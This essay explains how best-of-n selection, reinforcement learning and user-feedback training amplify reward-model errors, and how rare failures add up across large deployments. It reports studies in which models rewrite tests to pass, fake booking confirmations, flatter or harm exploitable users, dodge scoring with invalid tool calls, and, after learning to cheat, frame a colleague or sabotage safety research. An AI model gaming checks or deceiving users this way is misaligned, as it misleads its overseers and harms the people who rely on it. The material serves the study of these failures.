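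In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem and found that the accuracy of the selected solution levelled off instead of falling. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model, 128 problems from a harder maths collection. At least one solution was right for 82.9% of problems with 100 solutions each, and for 98.44% with 10,000. But a system has to pick one solution to return. When majority voting or a reward model picked it, accuracy rose over the same range from 40.50% to 41.41% at most, or about one more problem out of 128.

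Extra attempts helped much more when a tool could check each one. On a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, Brown and colleagues raised the share that a model fixed from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains why the gains from majority voting stop. As the number of votes grows, the winner settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more votes only make it more certain to win. Accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems for which the most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick find that the winner has usually settled within a few dozen votes.

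Their explanation doesn't directly apply to reward models. Best-of-n can return a rare answer if it has the highest score, so its limit depends on the scores of the right and wrong answers, not on how common they are. This may be why one experiment found a fall and the other a plateau, but they also used different policies, scorers and problems.

Bay and Yearick also warn against overinterpreting large numbers of samples. Repeated attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information about overall accuracy than attempts at different problems. If the correlation between attempts is 0.1, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than ten independent attempts. Brown and colleagues' 10,000 solutions per problem give precise results for those 128 problems, but don't compensate for the small number of problems.

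### Tests that pass wrong code

Automatic tests can also be wrong. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that keep generating programs until one passes a set of tests. They accepted programs using the limited tests in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, then checked those programs with a far more thorough set. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

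More attempts don't make the tests stricter, so even with unlimited attempts, a system can't be right more often than its passing programs are. Weaker models wrote more incorrect programs that passed the tests. For some of them, the highest accuracy possible with unlimited attempts was lower than the accuracy of a stronger model, GPT-4o, on a single attempt.

The share of accepted programs that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts. The model solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to the hard tasks, where an accepted program was more likely to be wrong.

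Suppose a model faces 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. On an easy task, each attempt has a 70% chance of producing a correct program and a 2% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. On a hard task, the chances are 1% and 2%. A correct program earns 1 point, a wrong one that passes loses 4, and a task left unsolved scores 0.

| Attempts allowed per task | Correct programs | Wrong programs accepted | Net points |
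|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 2 | 41 |
| 3 | 67 | 4 | 53 |
| 10 | 71 | 7 | 42 |
| 100 | 78 | 21 | −6 |

Extra attempts never reduce the number of correct programs, so they do no harm if mistakes carry no penalty. When the penalty is large, the best limit in this example is three attempts per task. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar result in their experiments: when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. When the penalty was high enough, it was better not to use the model at all.

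The increase in wrong programs was steep for some models and gradual for others, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They used tests written by people, whereas a deployed system would often have to rely on tests generated by a model, which might be worse.

Unlike best-of-n, these systems give each program only a pass or a fail and return the first that passes, so they never favour a wrong program for having an extreme score. That is why the number of correct programs in the table levels off instead of falling.

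### Robots with a faulty simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, used best-of-n to control a simulated robot arm. The policy received camera images and a written instruction and proposed short sequences of movements. At each decision, the system drew up to 75 proposals and ran each one in a simulator, which scored it for task progress and safety. The robot carried out the proposal with the highest combined score before the system drew a new set.

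The researchers deliberately put errors into the simulator that did the scoring. In one version, the predicted positions of objects were off by about 10 cm in each direction. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They rescored the chosen movements in an accurate simulator to measure true reward. They ran each of 60 cases ten times and counted a run as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking any safety rule.

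Across all 60 cases, more candidates still helped slightly.

| Scoring simulator | Candidates (n) | Safe completions | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Faulty, average of three versions | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

The faulty simulators achieved just over half of the possible gain in safe completions but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. Measuring only completed tasks would therefore understate the harm from the errors.

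Some cases became much worse as n increased. In one group of tasks near simulated people, where the scoring simulator made the arm respond too strongly, safe completions fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a soda can handover task with the position errors, completions fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. In a frying pan placement task, proxy reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196 over the same range, while true reward fell from just above zero to just below it. The robot almost never finished that task, though it always did with the accurate simulator.

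Khattar and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results, so the cases show what can happen but not how often. Each individual task also had only ten runs, and the soda-can result is a drop from five successes to one. The result for tasks near people is better supported, because a similar fall appeared when the researchers ran each task 18 times. But the average proxy reward for those tasks fell too, so the result isn't a clear case of the score rising while quality fell.

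The strongest evidence that larger searches exploit the errors comes from movements that broke a safety rule but that the faulty simulator classified as safe. Between n = 5 and n = 75, the number of decisions with such a movement rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. A filter based on the same simulator couldn't have removed these movements, because it would also have classified them as safe.

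With the position errors, the researchers applied such a filter to saved decisions, and the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161. This comparison is harder to interpret because at n = 5 it leaves out 268 decisions for which none of the five candidates looked safe, and their exclusion may account for part of the increase.

Two remedies had mixed results. The first was to choose among the 75 candidates at random, giving higher-scoring ones better chances, instead of always taking the top one. At the best setting for each kind of error, the share of safe completions rose from 48.7% to 53.0% with the weak arm, from 47.8% to 52.2% with the strong arm and from 44.5% to 45.8% with the position errors. No single setting worked best for every kind of error.

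Two of those results are better than the 49.8% achieved by always picking the accurate simulator's top score. The difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that the accurate score is an imperfect guide, since it looks only five steps ahead while a run can last 200.

The other remedy changed the weights of safety and progress in the combined score. This largely fixed the problem in the group of tasks near people, where safe completions at n = 75 reached 86%. Across a wider set of tasks, safe completions rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% with the strong arm and fell from 54.2% to 48.8% with the weak arm. With the position errors, the fitting procedure gave safety no weight, and safe completions rose by about two points, but violations rose too.

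Because the researchers created the errors themselves, they could check exactly which scores were wrong. But a misplaced object in a simulator is a very different kind of error from those of a model trained on human comparisons, which might favour confident answers because labellers did. No person judged whether the robot's behaviour was acceptable. The experiment shows how best-of-n responds to known errors, but not how large or common errors are in reward models trained on human judgements.

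### Ranking what a safety filter lets through

Language model systems often use a safety filter to reject candidate outputs that look unsafe and a reward model to pick the best of those remaining. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studied what happens when the filter misses an unsafe output and the reward model gives it a high score. The paper calls the selection of such an output safety hacking.

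In a simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe but passed, and the filter rejected the other 60%. The spread of the reward model's errors was five times as large on unsafe outputs as on safe ones. The share of returned outputs that were unsafe rose from about 2% with one candidate to nearly 100% with 8,192. When the errors had the same spread for both kinds of output, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 candidates.

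Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 harmful or adversarial prompts. They drew 256 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and ranked those that passed with the Beaver reward model. To determine which responses were unsafe, they used a separate classifier from HarmBench, a collection of tests for harmful behaviour.

The share of returned responses that the classifier labelled unsafe rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept everything else the same, including the candidate responses and the filter's decisions. With Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%. If a filter lets through some unsafe responses, the reward model can still select one, and in this test the choice of reward model determined whether a larger n made the system safer or less safe.

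At n = 256, an unsafe response could win in two ways. In 1.6% of cases, the filter had left no safe response to choose from, whichever reward model was used for ranking. An unsafe response could also score higher than an available safe one, which happened 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

The unsafe share rose by less, from 12.1% to 14.8%, with a different filter (ShieldGemma) and Beaver as the reward model. These figures exclude prompts for which the system rejected every candidate and returned nothing. Such prompts became much rarer as n grew, falling from 14% to 1% with ShieldGemma. The share of all prompts that received an unsafe response therefore probably rose by more than the published rates did.

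The researchers also tested a selection rule that limits how strongly the system can favour high-scoring responses. With Beaver, the rule kept the unsafe share closer to the level from random choice among the responses that passed. With Skywork at n = 256, the unsafe share was 8.7% under the rule and 6.8% under ordinary best-of-n, because Skywork ranked safe responses higher and the rule limited that benefit too.

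The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, and Wachi and colleagues don't treat its labels as ground truth. If it flags some harmless responses that Beaver scores highly, part of the measured increase in unsafe responses is classifier error. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, scored responses for both safety and usefulness, and with Beaver, those scores also got worse as n grew. That makes a real decline more likely, but both judges are language models and may share mistakes that a human reviewer would catch.

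## How training spreads a reward error to every output

In reinforcement learning, when the reward model scores an output too highly, the next update makes the policy more likely to produce that output. The reward model then overrates it again each time it appears, so an error that at first affected only occasional outputs can come to affect nearly all of them.

### From one overrated reply to a habit

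The simplest version of this loop uses best-of-n during training. With n = 4, the developer samples four outputs for each training request, trains the policy to imitate the one the reward model scores highest, and repeats this with the new policy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a loop of this kind, with a KL penalty, to train a version of Meta's chatbot.

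Suppose again that the support assistant falsely promises a refund in one reply in 10,000, and that the reward model scores that reply above all others. If the policy imitates the winners perfectly and there is no penalty, the false promise spreads as follows.

| Rounds of training | Replies with the false promise | Best-of-n with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | n = 1 |
| 1 | 0.04% | n = 4 |
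| 2 | 0.16% | n = 16 |
| 4 | 2.5% | n = 256 |
| 5 | 9.7% | n = 1,024 |
| 6 | 34% | n = 4,096 |
| 7 | 81% | n = 16,384 |
| 8 | 99.9% | n = 65,536 |

The last column follows from how the rounds combine. In the second round, each of the four candidates is equivalent to the best of four replies from the base policy, so the winner is equivalent to the best of 16. After k rounds, the policy matches best-of-n with n = 4^k. Eight rounds use only 32 candidates per training request, and the finished policy needs to sample only one reply.

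Without training, best-of-4 selection could raise the rate of the false promise to at most four in 10,000, and the rate would return to one in 10,000 as soon as the developer stopped selecting. After training, switching off the reward model does not lower the rate, because training has changed the policy's weights.

The early rounds give little warning, because only 2.5% of replies contain the false promise after four rounds, but most contain it three rounds later. The start of this spread also depends on luck, because training can't reinforce a reply that the policy never writes. With 1,000 training requests, the first round produces 4,000 candidates, and there is only a one-in-three chance that any of them contains a false promise. Training is therefore much more likely to spread an exploit that the policy already writes occasionally than one it almost never writes.

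### What the KL penalty allows

The KL penalty limits this growth. With a penalty weight of w, training maximises the average proxy reward minus w times the KL divergence. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known formula for the policy that does best on this objective:

new probability = base probability × exp(proxy reward / w) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a request add up to one. Shapira and colleagues write β for 1/w, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty.

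Rearranging the formula shows why no policy can do better. The proxy reward of any output equals w × ln(new probability / base probability) + w × ln Z. Substituting this into the objective for any other policy gives w × ln Z minus w times that policy's KL divergence from the one in the formula. The first term is the same for every policy, and KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the two policies are identical.

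Z cancels when we compare two outputs. If one scores 5 points higher than the other, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(5/w). The next table applies this to the false refund promise, assuming that every other reply scores 5 points lower.

| Penalty weight (w) | Odds multiplied by | Replies with the false promise | Candidates best-of-n would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 1.5% | about 147 |
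| 0.5 | 22,026 | 69% | about 11,600 |

Halving the penalty weight squares the factor by which a score advantage multiplies an output's odds, so a modest change in the weight can turn a rare faulty reply into the usual one. At a weight of 0.5, each additional point of advantage multiplies the odds by 7.4.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and developers often stop well before reaching it, but the formula still gives the direction in which training changes the policy. Shapira and colleagues use it to work out when training amplifies an unwanted behaviour. Their example is sycophancy, where a user states a false belief and the policy either agrees with it or corrects it. They prove that training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(proxy reward / w) under the base policy is higher for replies that agree than for replies that correct the user.

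With a strong penalty, whether training favours corrections or agreeing replies depends on which kind has the higher average score. With a weak penalty, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can outweigh the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both sets of scores are normally distributed, with corrections averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and agreeing replies averaging 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. At a penalty weight of 4, training lowers the odds of agreement by about 6%. At a weight of 1 it raises them by 65%, and at 0.5 it multiplies them by 20. The direction changes at a weight of 2, so a developer who tested a lightly optimised policy, trained at a weight above 2, would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

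Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for best-of-n, where only the ranking of the replies matters. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and the policy's behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried.

### Learning to cheat at a number puzzle

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small test that let them watch a policy move from solving problems to cheating. The model must use ordinary arithmetic to combine a given list of numbers into a target number. It works with two program files, one containing the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and the other containing the code that checks the answer.

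The model can edit both files, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that every answer passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. An output counts as reward hacking when the test passes but the answer is wrong.

The researchers first trained eight open models with reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at solving the puzzle, even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

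They then added a step that many developers use before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This filter removed honest attempts that failed, but it kept solutions in which o4-mini had passed by cheating, as it occasionally did when it couldn't find an answer. About 1.2% of the final dataset, or fewer than 200 examples, showed cheating, and nobody had planted those examples.

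After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate in some models, sometimes within about 100 updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached 80–90% during training. As the rate rose, some models stopped solving puzzles they could solve before. But Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated after the same training, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

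To find out whether those models had seen too few examples, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. More contamination made cheating start sooner. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cheating rate ended near 80% at all three contamination levels. In Qwen2.5-3B, it levelled off at about 19% with 5% contamination. With 10% or 20%, the Qwen models reached roughly 45–52%. Contamination can't be the only influence, since Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had reached about 60% with no fine-tuning. Perhaps the honest solutions in the fine-tuning data helped that model solve more puzzles.

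The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its own way to cheat, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues tried several countermeasures on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most prone to cheating. In one, called inoculation prompting, they told the model during training to exploit the loophole, then removed that instruction when the model was used. This is meant to make the model associate cheating with the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit.

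| Countermeasure | Cheating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to alter the tests | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Below 20% | Levelled off near 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none once the instruction is gone | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Reward penalty for cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing cheating examples before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78%, the highest of all |

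The instructions stopped the cheating, but the model didn't go back to solving puzzles. A developer who measured only cheating would have rated the instructions a success.

With the penalty, a real solution received a reward of 1, a failed test received 0, and a solution that cheated received between 0.25 and 0.75, so cheating was still rewarded more than failing. If the model can solve a share s of the puzzles, an honest attempt receives s on average, and cheating is rewarded more whenever s is below the reward for cheating. Honesty is therefore the better strategy only if the model can solve more than three-quarters of the puzzles under the mildest penalty, or more than a quarter under the harshest. As expected, the larger penalties worked better.

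Removing the examples of cheating gave the best result, but someone has to check every example against the right answer. For a fixed dataset, this only has to be done once. The penalty needs a detector running throughout training. That detector was easy to build here because cheating always meant altering a file, but comparing files cannot detect unjustified confidence in a support assistant.

### Habits that spread beyond the rewarded task

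The formula for the best policy treats each request separately. But a language model uses the same weights for every request, so an update on one kind of request also changes the replies to others.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. The reward signal that OpenAI designed for ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality unintentionally favoured replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, outputs that mentioned these creatures tended to score higher than outputs for the same task that didn't.

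Responses written with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The other third of the mentions appeared in responses written without the Nerdy personality, where this reward signal had never applied. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with the Nerdy instructions as without them.

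The habit also passed from one model to the next. OpenAI used model-written replies as fine-tuning data, and many of the examples for GPT-5.5 contained goblins or gremlins. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. It was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. It also added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, as a stopgap.

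Cheating can spread in the same way. Khalifa and colleagues gave their puzzle-trained models ordinary programming tasks from HumanEval and let them see some of the tests. Among the solutions that passed those tests, they measured the share that relied on cheating, for instance by copying the expected answers into the program. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% before training to 41% after. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models hadn't practised copying answers on the puzzles, where they usually cheated by rewriting the test. A language model labelled the solutions, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

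EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar test with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of them, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used the others more often, whether or not they were asked to. Qwen models did so only when asked.

More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may also start to behave badly in unrelated matters, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in its training environments went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. Outsiders couldn't check this directly, because neither the models nor the environments were public.

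In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models. They trained the models on programming problems with three known loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. In another, the models learned about the loopholes beforehand from about 70,000 artificial documents, such as blog posts and research papers.

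In the version with instructions, all four models learned to cheat at most settings of the KL penalty. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the runs the researchers singled out as most misaligned, the rate of bad behaviour averaged between 4% and 6.4% across six evaluations. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed.

After training on documents, one run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model averaged 12.8% across the evaluations. Nearly all of that came from one evaluation, in which a trading assistant can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. The model did so 65% of the time, while its rates on the other evaluations were 5.5% or lower. A second run of the same model framed the colleague 39% of the time. Because two runs of the same recipe differed this much, a single run is weak evidence of what the recipe usually produces.

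The documents also complicate the comparison, because in two of the four models they raised the rate of bad behaviour before reinforcement learning began. Golechha and colleagues therefore trained other models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. Compared with these, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had clearly become worse, but the evidence was weaker for the smaller Olmo model.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more regular pattern in another open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and told the model about two ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training. Its misalignment scores rose as the cheating began, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

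The wording of the training instructions made a large difference to misalignment. When they described cheating as aligned behaviour in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that hadn't. The misalignment seems to come partly from what the model associates with cheating, not just from the reward. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions in their models, so they may not always work.

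Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and defended that view when challenged, but its stated view was a poor guide to how training on reward hacking would affect it. After reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents.

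These scores average ten measures, all judged by a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scenarios invite bad behaviour, for example by giving the model material it could use for blackmail, so the scores don't estimate how often a deployed assistant would misbehave. The evidence that cheating spreads to similar tasks is considerably stronger than the evidence that it spreads to everything else.

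### Training on users' reactions

In all these experiments, training ended before anyone used the model. Some developers also train on reactions to outputs after deployment. The number of delivered outputs, N, then affects the optimisation, because more deliveries produce more reactions to use as rewards.

Meta's chatbot lets users attach a heart to a reply, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the hearts, using a million examples, 100,000 of which had one. If each of those hearts came from a different reply, collecting them took about 100 million replies. At the same rate, a service with a million replies would have collected about a thousand hearts.

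They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase is roughly 28 more for every 100,000 replies. Training produced these extra hearts by making the chatbot's tone noticeably more bubbly.

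Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts increased, and safety scores fell in both versions. The heart score tended to penalise justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. When the researchers optimised too far, the model began ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model may have learned to give goodbyes high scores.

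Before this training, the heart score had looked like an excellent measure because its correlation with changes in the actual heart rate was 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But Meta hadn't optimised any of those versions directly for hearts. A score can predict reactions to ordinary replies very well and still fail on the replies a chatbot learns to give when it is trained to raise that score.

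OpenAI met a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. Within days, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

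Adding a second reward signal can make training encourage a habit it would otherwise discourage. Suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points below a frank one on the main signal, but 3 points above it in users' ratings. With only the main signal and a penalty weight of 0.5, training divides the odds of flattery by about 55. If the two signals are averaged equally, flattery scores half a point higher than frankness, and training with the same penalty weight multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

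Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had added to training. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will look like an improvement in such a trial.

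OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and the update also made several other changes, including to memory, so the ratings may not be the only cause. The company hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a more extreme version of this danger with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings given by other language models. In one setting, the tool for booking a ticket failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about problems such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage the behaviour if that earned a good rating.

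Most real users presumably wouldn't reward such advice, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their character descriptions and gave harmful replies almost only to them. It still gave the other users suitable advice.

The majority offers no protection because the formula for the best policy applies to each request separately, and the request includes any information about the user available to the model. If flattery scores best with one kind of user, the best policy flatters those users, whether they are 2% of the population or half of it. Their share affects how soon the harmful reply comes up in training, but a busy service often serves even small groups. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about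 the person who will rate its answer.

With 2% gameable users, the trained models scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not detect the harmful advice. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

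The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of the trip, which the filter was worse at recognising. All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote some of them to reward harm, so the experiment shows what training does with such users but not how common they are.

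### When live use corrects the score

Real users can also expose an error that no test was designed to catch. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy internally for months without developing a test for it. It began to release the sycophantic update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, after three days of use by a public of some 500 million people a week, it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

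The strongest argument for training on live use comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas a programmer whose code doesn't work will complain, so each attempt at reward hacking becomes something like a bug report.

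In a trial with users, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error, but they measure things programmers care about.

Composer also learned two exploits. Cursor had been discarding examples with an invalid tool request, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't earn a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions instead. The share of replies with edits was dropping sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

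Cursor fixed both exploits by changing the scoring. Collecting more data under the old rules would have strengthened them. The company found the second exploit by monitoring how often the model edited code, and its account doesn't mention complaints from users. Jackson and colleagues also say their argument holds only if the reward captures what users really want.

Ratings can correct an error or reinforce it, depending largely on how many users discover it before they rate the reply. Suppose the support assistant says flatly that a repair is free when it isn't. Users who believe this rate the reply +1, users who find out in time rate it −1, and an honest hedged reply averages 0.2. Training then favours the flat reply if fewer than 40% of users find out in time, and makes it rarer if more than 40% do. For example, the flat reply averages 0.8 if 10% find out and −0.2 if 60% do.

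Collecting ten million ratings instead of a thousand gives a more precise measurement of the average of 0.8, but that average is still too high.

Faults are easier to catch in programming, because users can see when code doesn't run, and Composer's users usually respond within an hour. A traveller given a booking that doesn't exist finds out at the airport, long after rating the response. People who enjoy flattery may never count it as a fault. When a fault affects only a few users, the overall figures barely change even if all of them complain.

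Frequent retraining can make a reward error grow quickly, but it also lets developers correct the error sooner. GPT-4o didn't get worse in the days before its rollback, because OpenAI wasn't retraining it on each day's ratings. A model with a new version every five hours goes through 14 versions in three days. If each version doubled the odds of a rewarded fault and nobody noticed for three days, those odds would grow about 16,000-fold. Once a developer has found the fault, the same five-hour cycle lets them release a correction that day.

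## How rare failures add up over a large deployment

A service with enough traffic will produce failures that never appeared in testing, even if the developer never changes the policy or its selection rule. The damage depends on how many failures occur and sometimes on whether they occur one at a time or all at once.

### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

Let p be the probability that a delivered output fails in some specified way, such as by falsely promising a refund. Over N outputs, the expected number of failures is Np. If outputs fail independently of each other, the chance of at least one failure has the same form as the earlier formula for a rare exploit under best-of-n:

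1 − (1 − p)^N

The table shows both quantities for a failure that occurs once in a million outputs.

| Outputs delivered (N) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% |

When the expected number of failures reaches 1, the chance of at least one failure is only 63%, because some batches of a million outputs contain several failures and others contain none.

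A billion outputs is a realistic volume for a large service. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) say in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that language models receive billions of queries a day, citing a news report about ChatGPT. At a billion outputs a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about a thousand times a day, and a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once.

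### What clean tests rule out

Suppose a developer tests 10,000 outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of tests.

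A rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures in a billion outputs. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the developer can't tell from 10,000 clean tests. To show with the same confidence that a billion outputs would contain no more than one failure on average, the developer would need 3 billion clean tests, three times the number of outputs they plan to deliver.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that graders recognise every failure. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

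### Selection multiplied by volume

The effects of selection and deployment volume multiply. Suppose the base policy produces a particular exploit once in a million outputs and the reward model scores it above everything else. By the rare-exploit formula, best-of-100 returns it about once in 10,000 requests.

The next table compares the results over a billion requests. Its last row uses the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with a penalty weight of 0.5 and an exploit that scores 5 points above every other reply.

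| How the service produces outputs | Chance of the exploit per output | Expected number in a billion | Chance that 10,000 tests reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unselected output | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1% |
| Best-of-16 | 16 in a million | 16,000 | 15% |
| Best-of-100 | 100 in a million | 100,000 | 63% |
| Policy trained on the score | 2.2% | about 22 million | almost 100% |

A billion best-of-100 outputs contain about as many exploits as 100 billion unselected ones. The service generates 100 billion candidates in both cases, and best-of-100 selection delivers nearly every exploit among them.

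The last column shows why a developer should test the complete system, with the same number of candidates per request as in deployment. If the developer tests 10,000 unselected outputs and finds no failures, the base failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. Best-of-100 selection could raise that to about 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion outputs. If the developer instead tested 10,000 outputs of the best-of-100 system and found no failures, the upper limit would stay at 300,000 failures.

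### Failures that arrive together

The expected number of failures is Np whether or not the failures are independent. The formula for the chance of at least one failure and the rule of three both require independence, which is a poor assumption for copies of one policy. Every copy has the same weights, so a request that causes one copy to fail is likely to cause the others to fail.

Two support assistants might each make a false refund promise once in a million replies. The first might do so at random, whatever the customer asks, and the second every time a customer mentions a certain discontinued kettle, which happens in one request in a million. A test on 10,000 typical requests would probably reveal neither problem.

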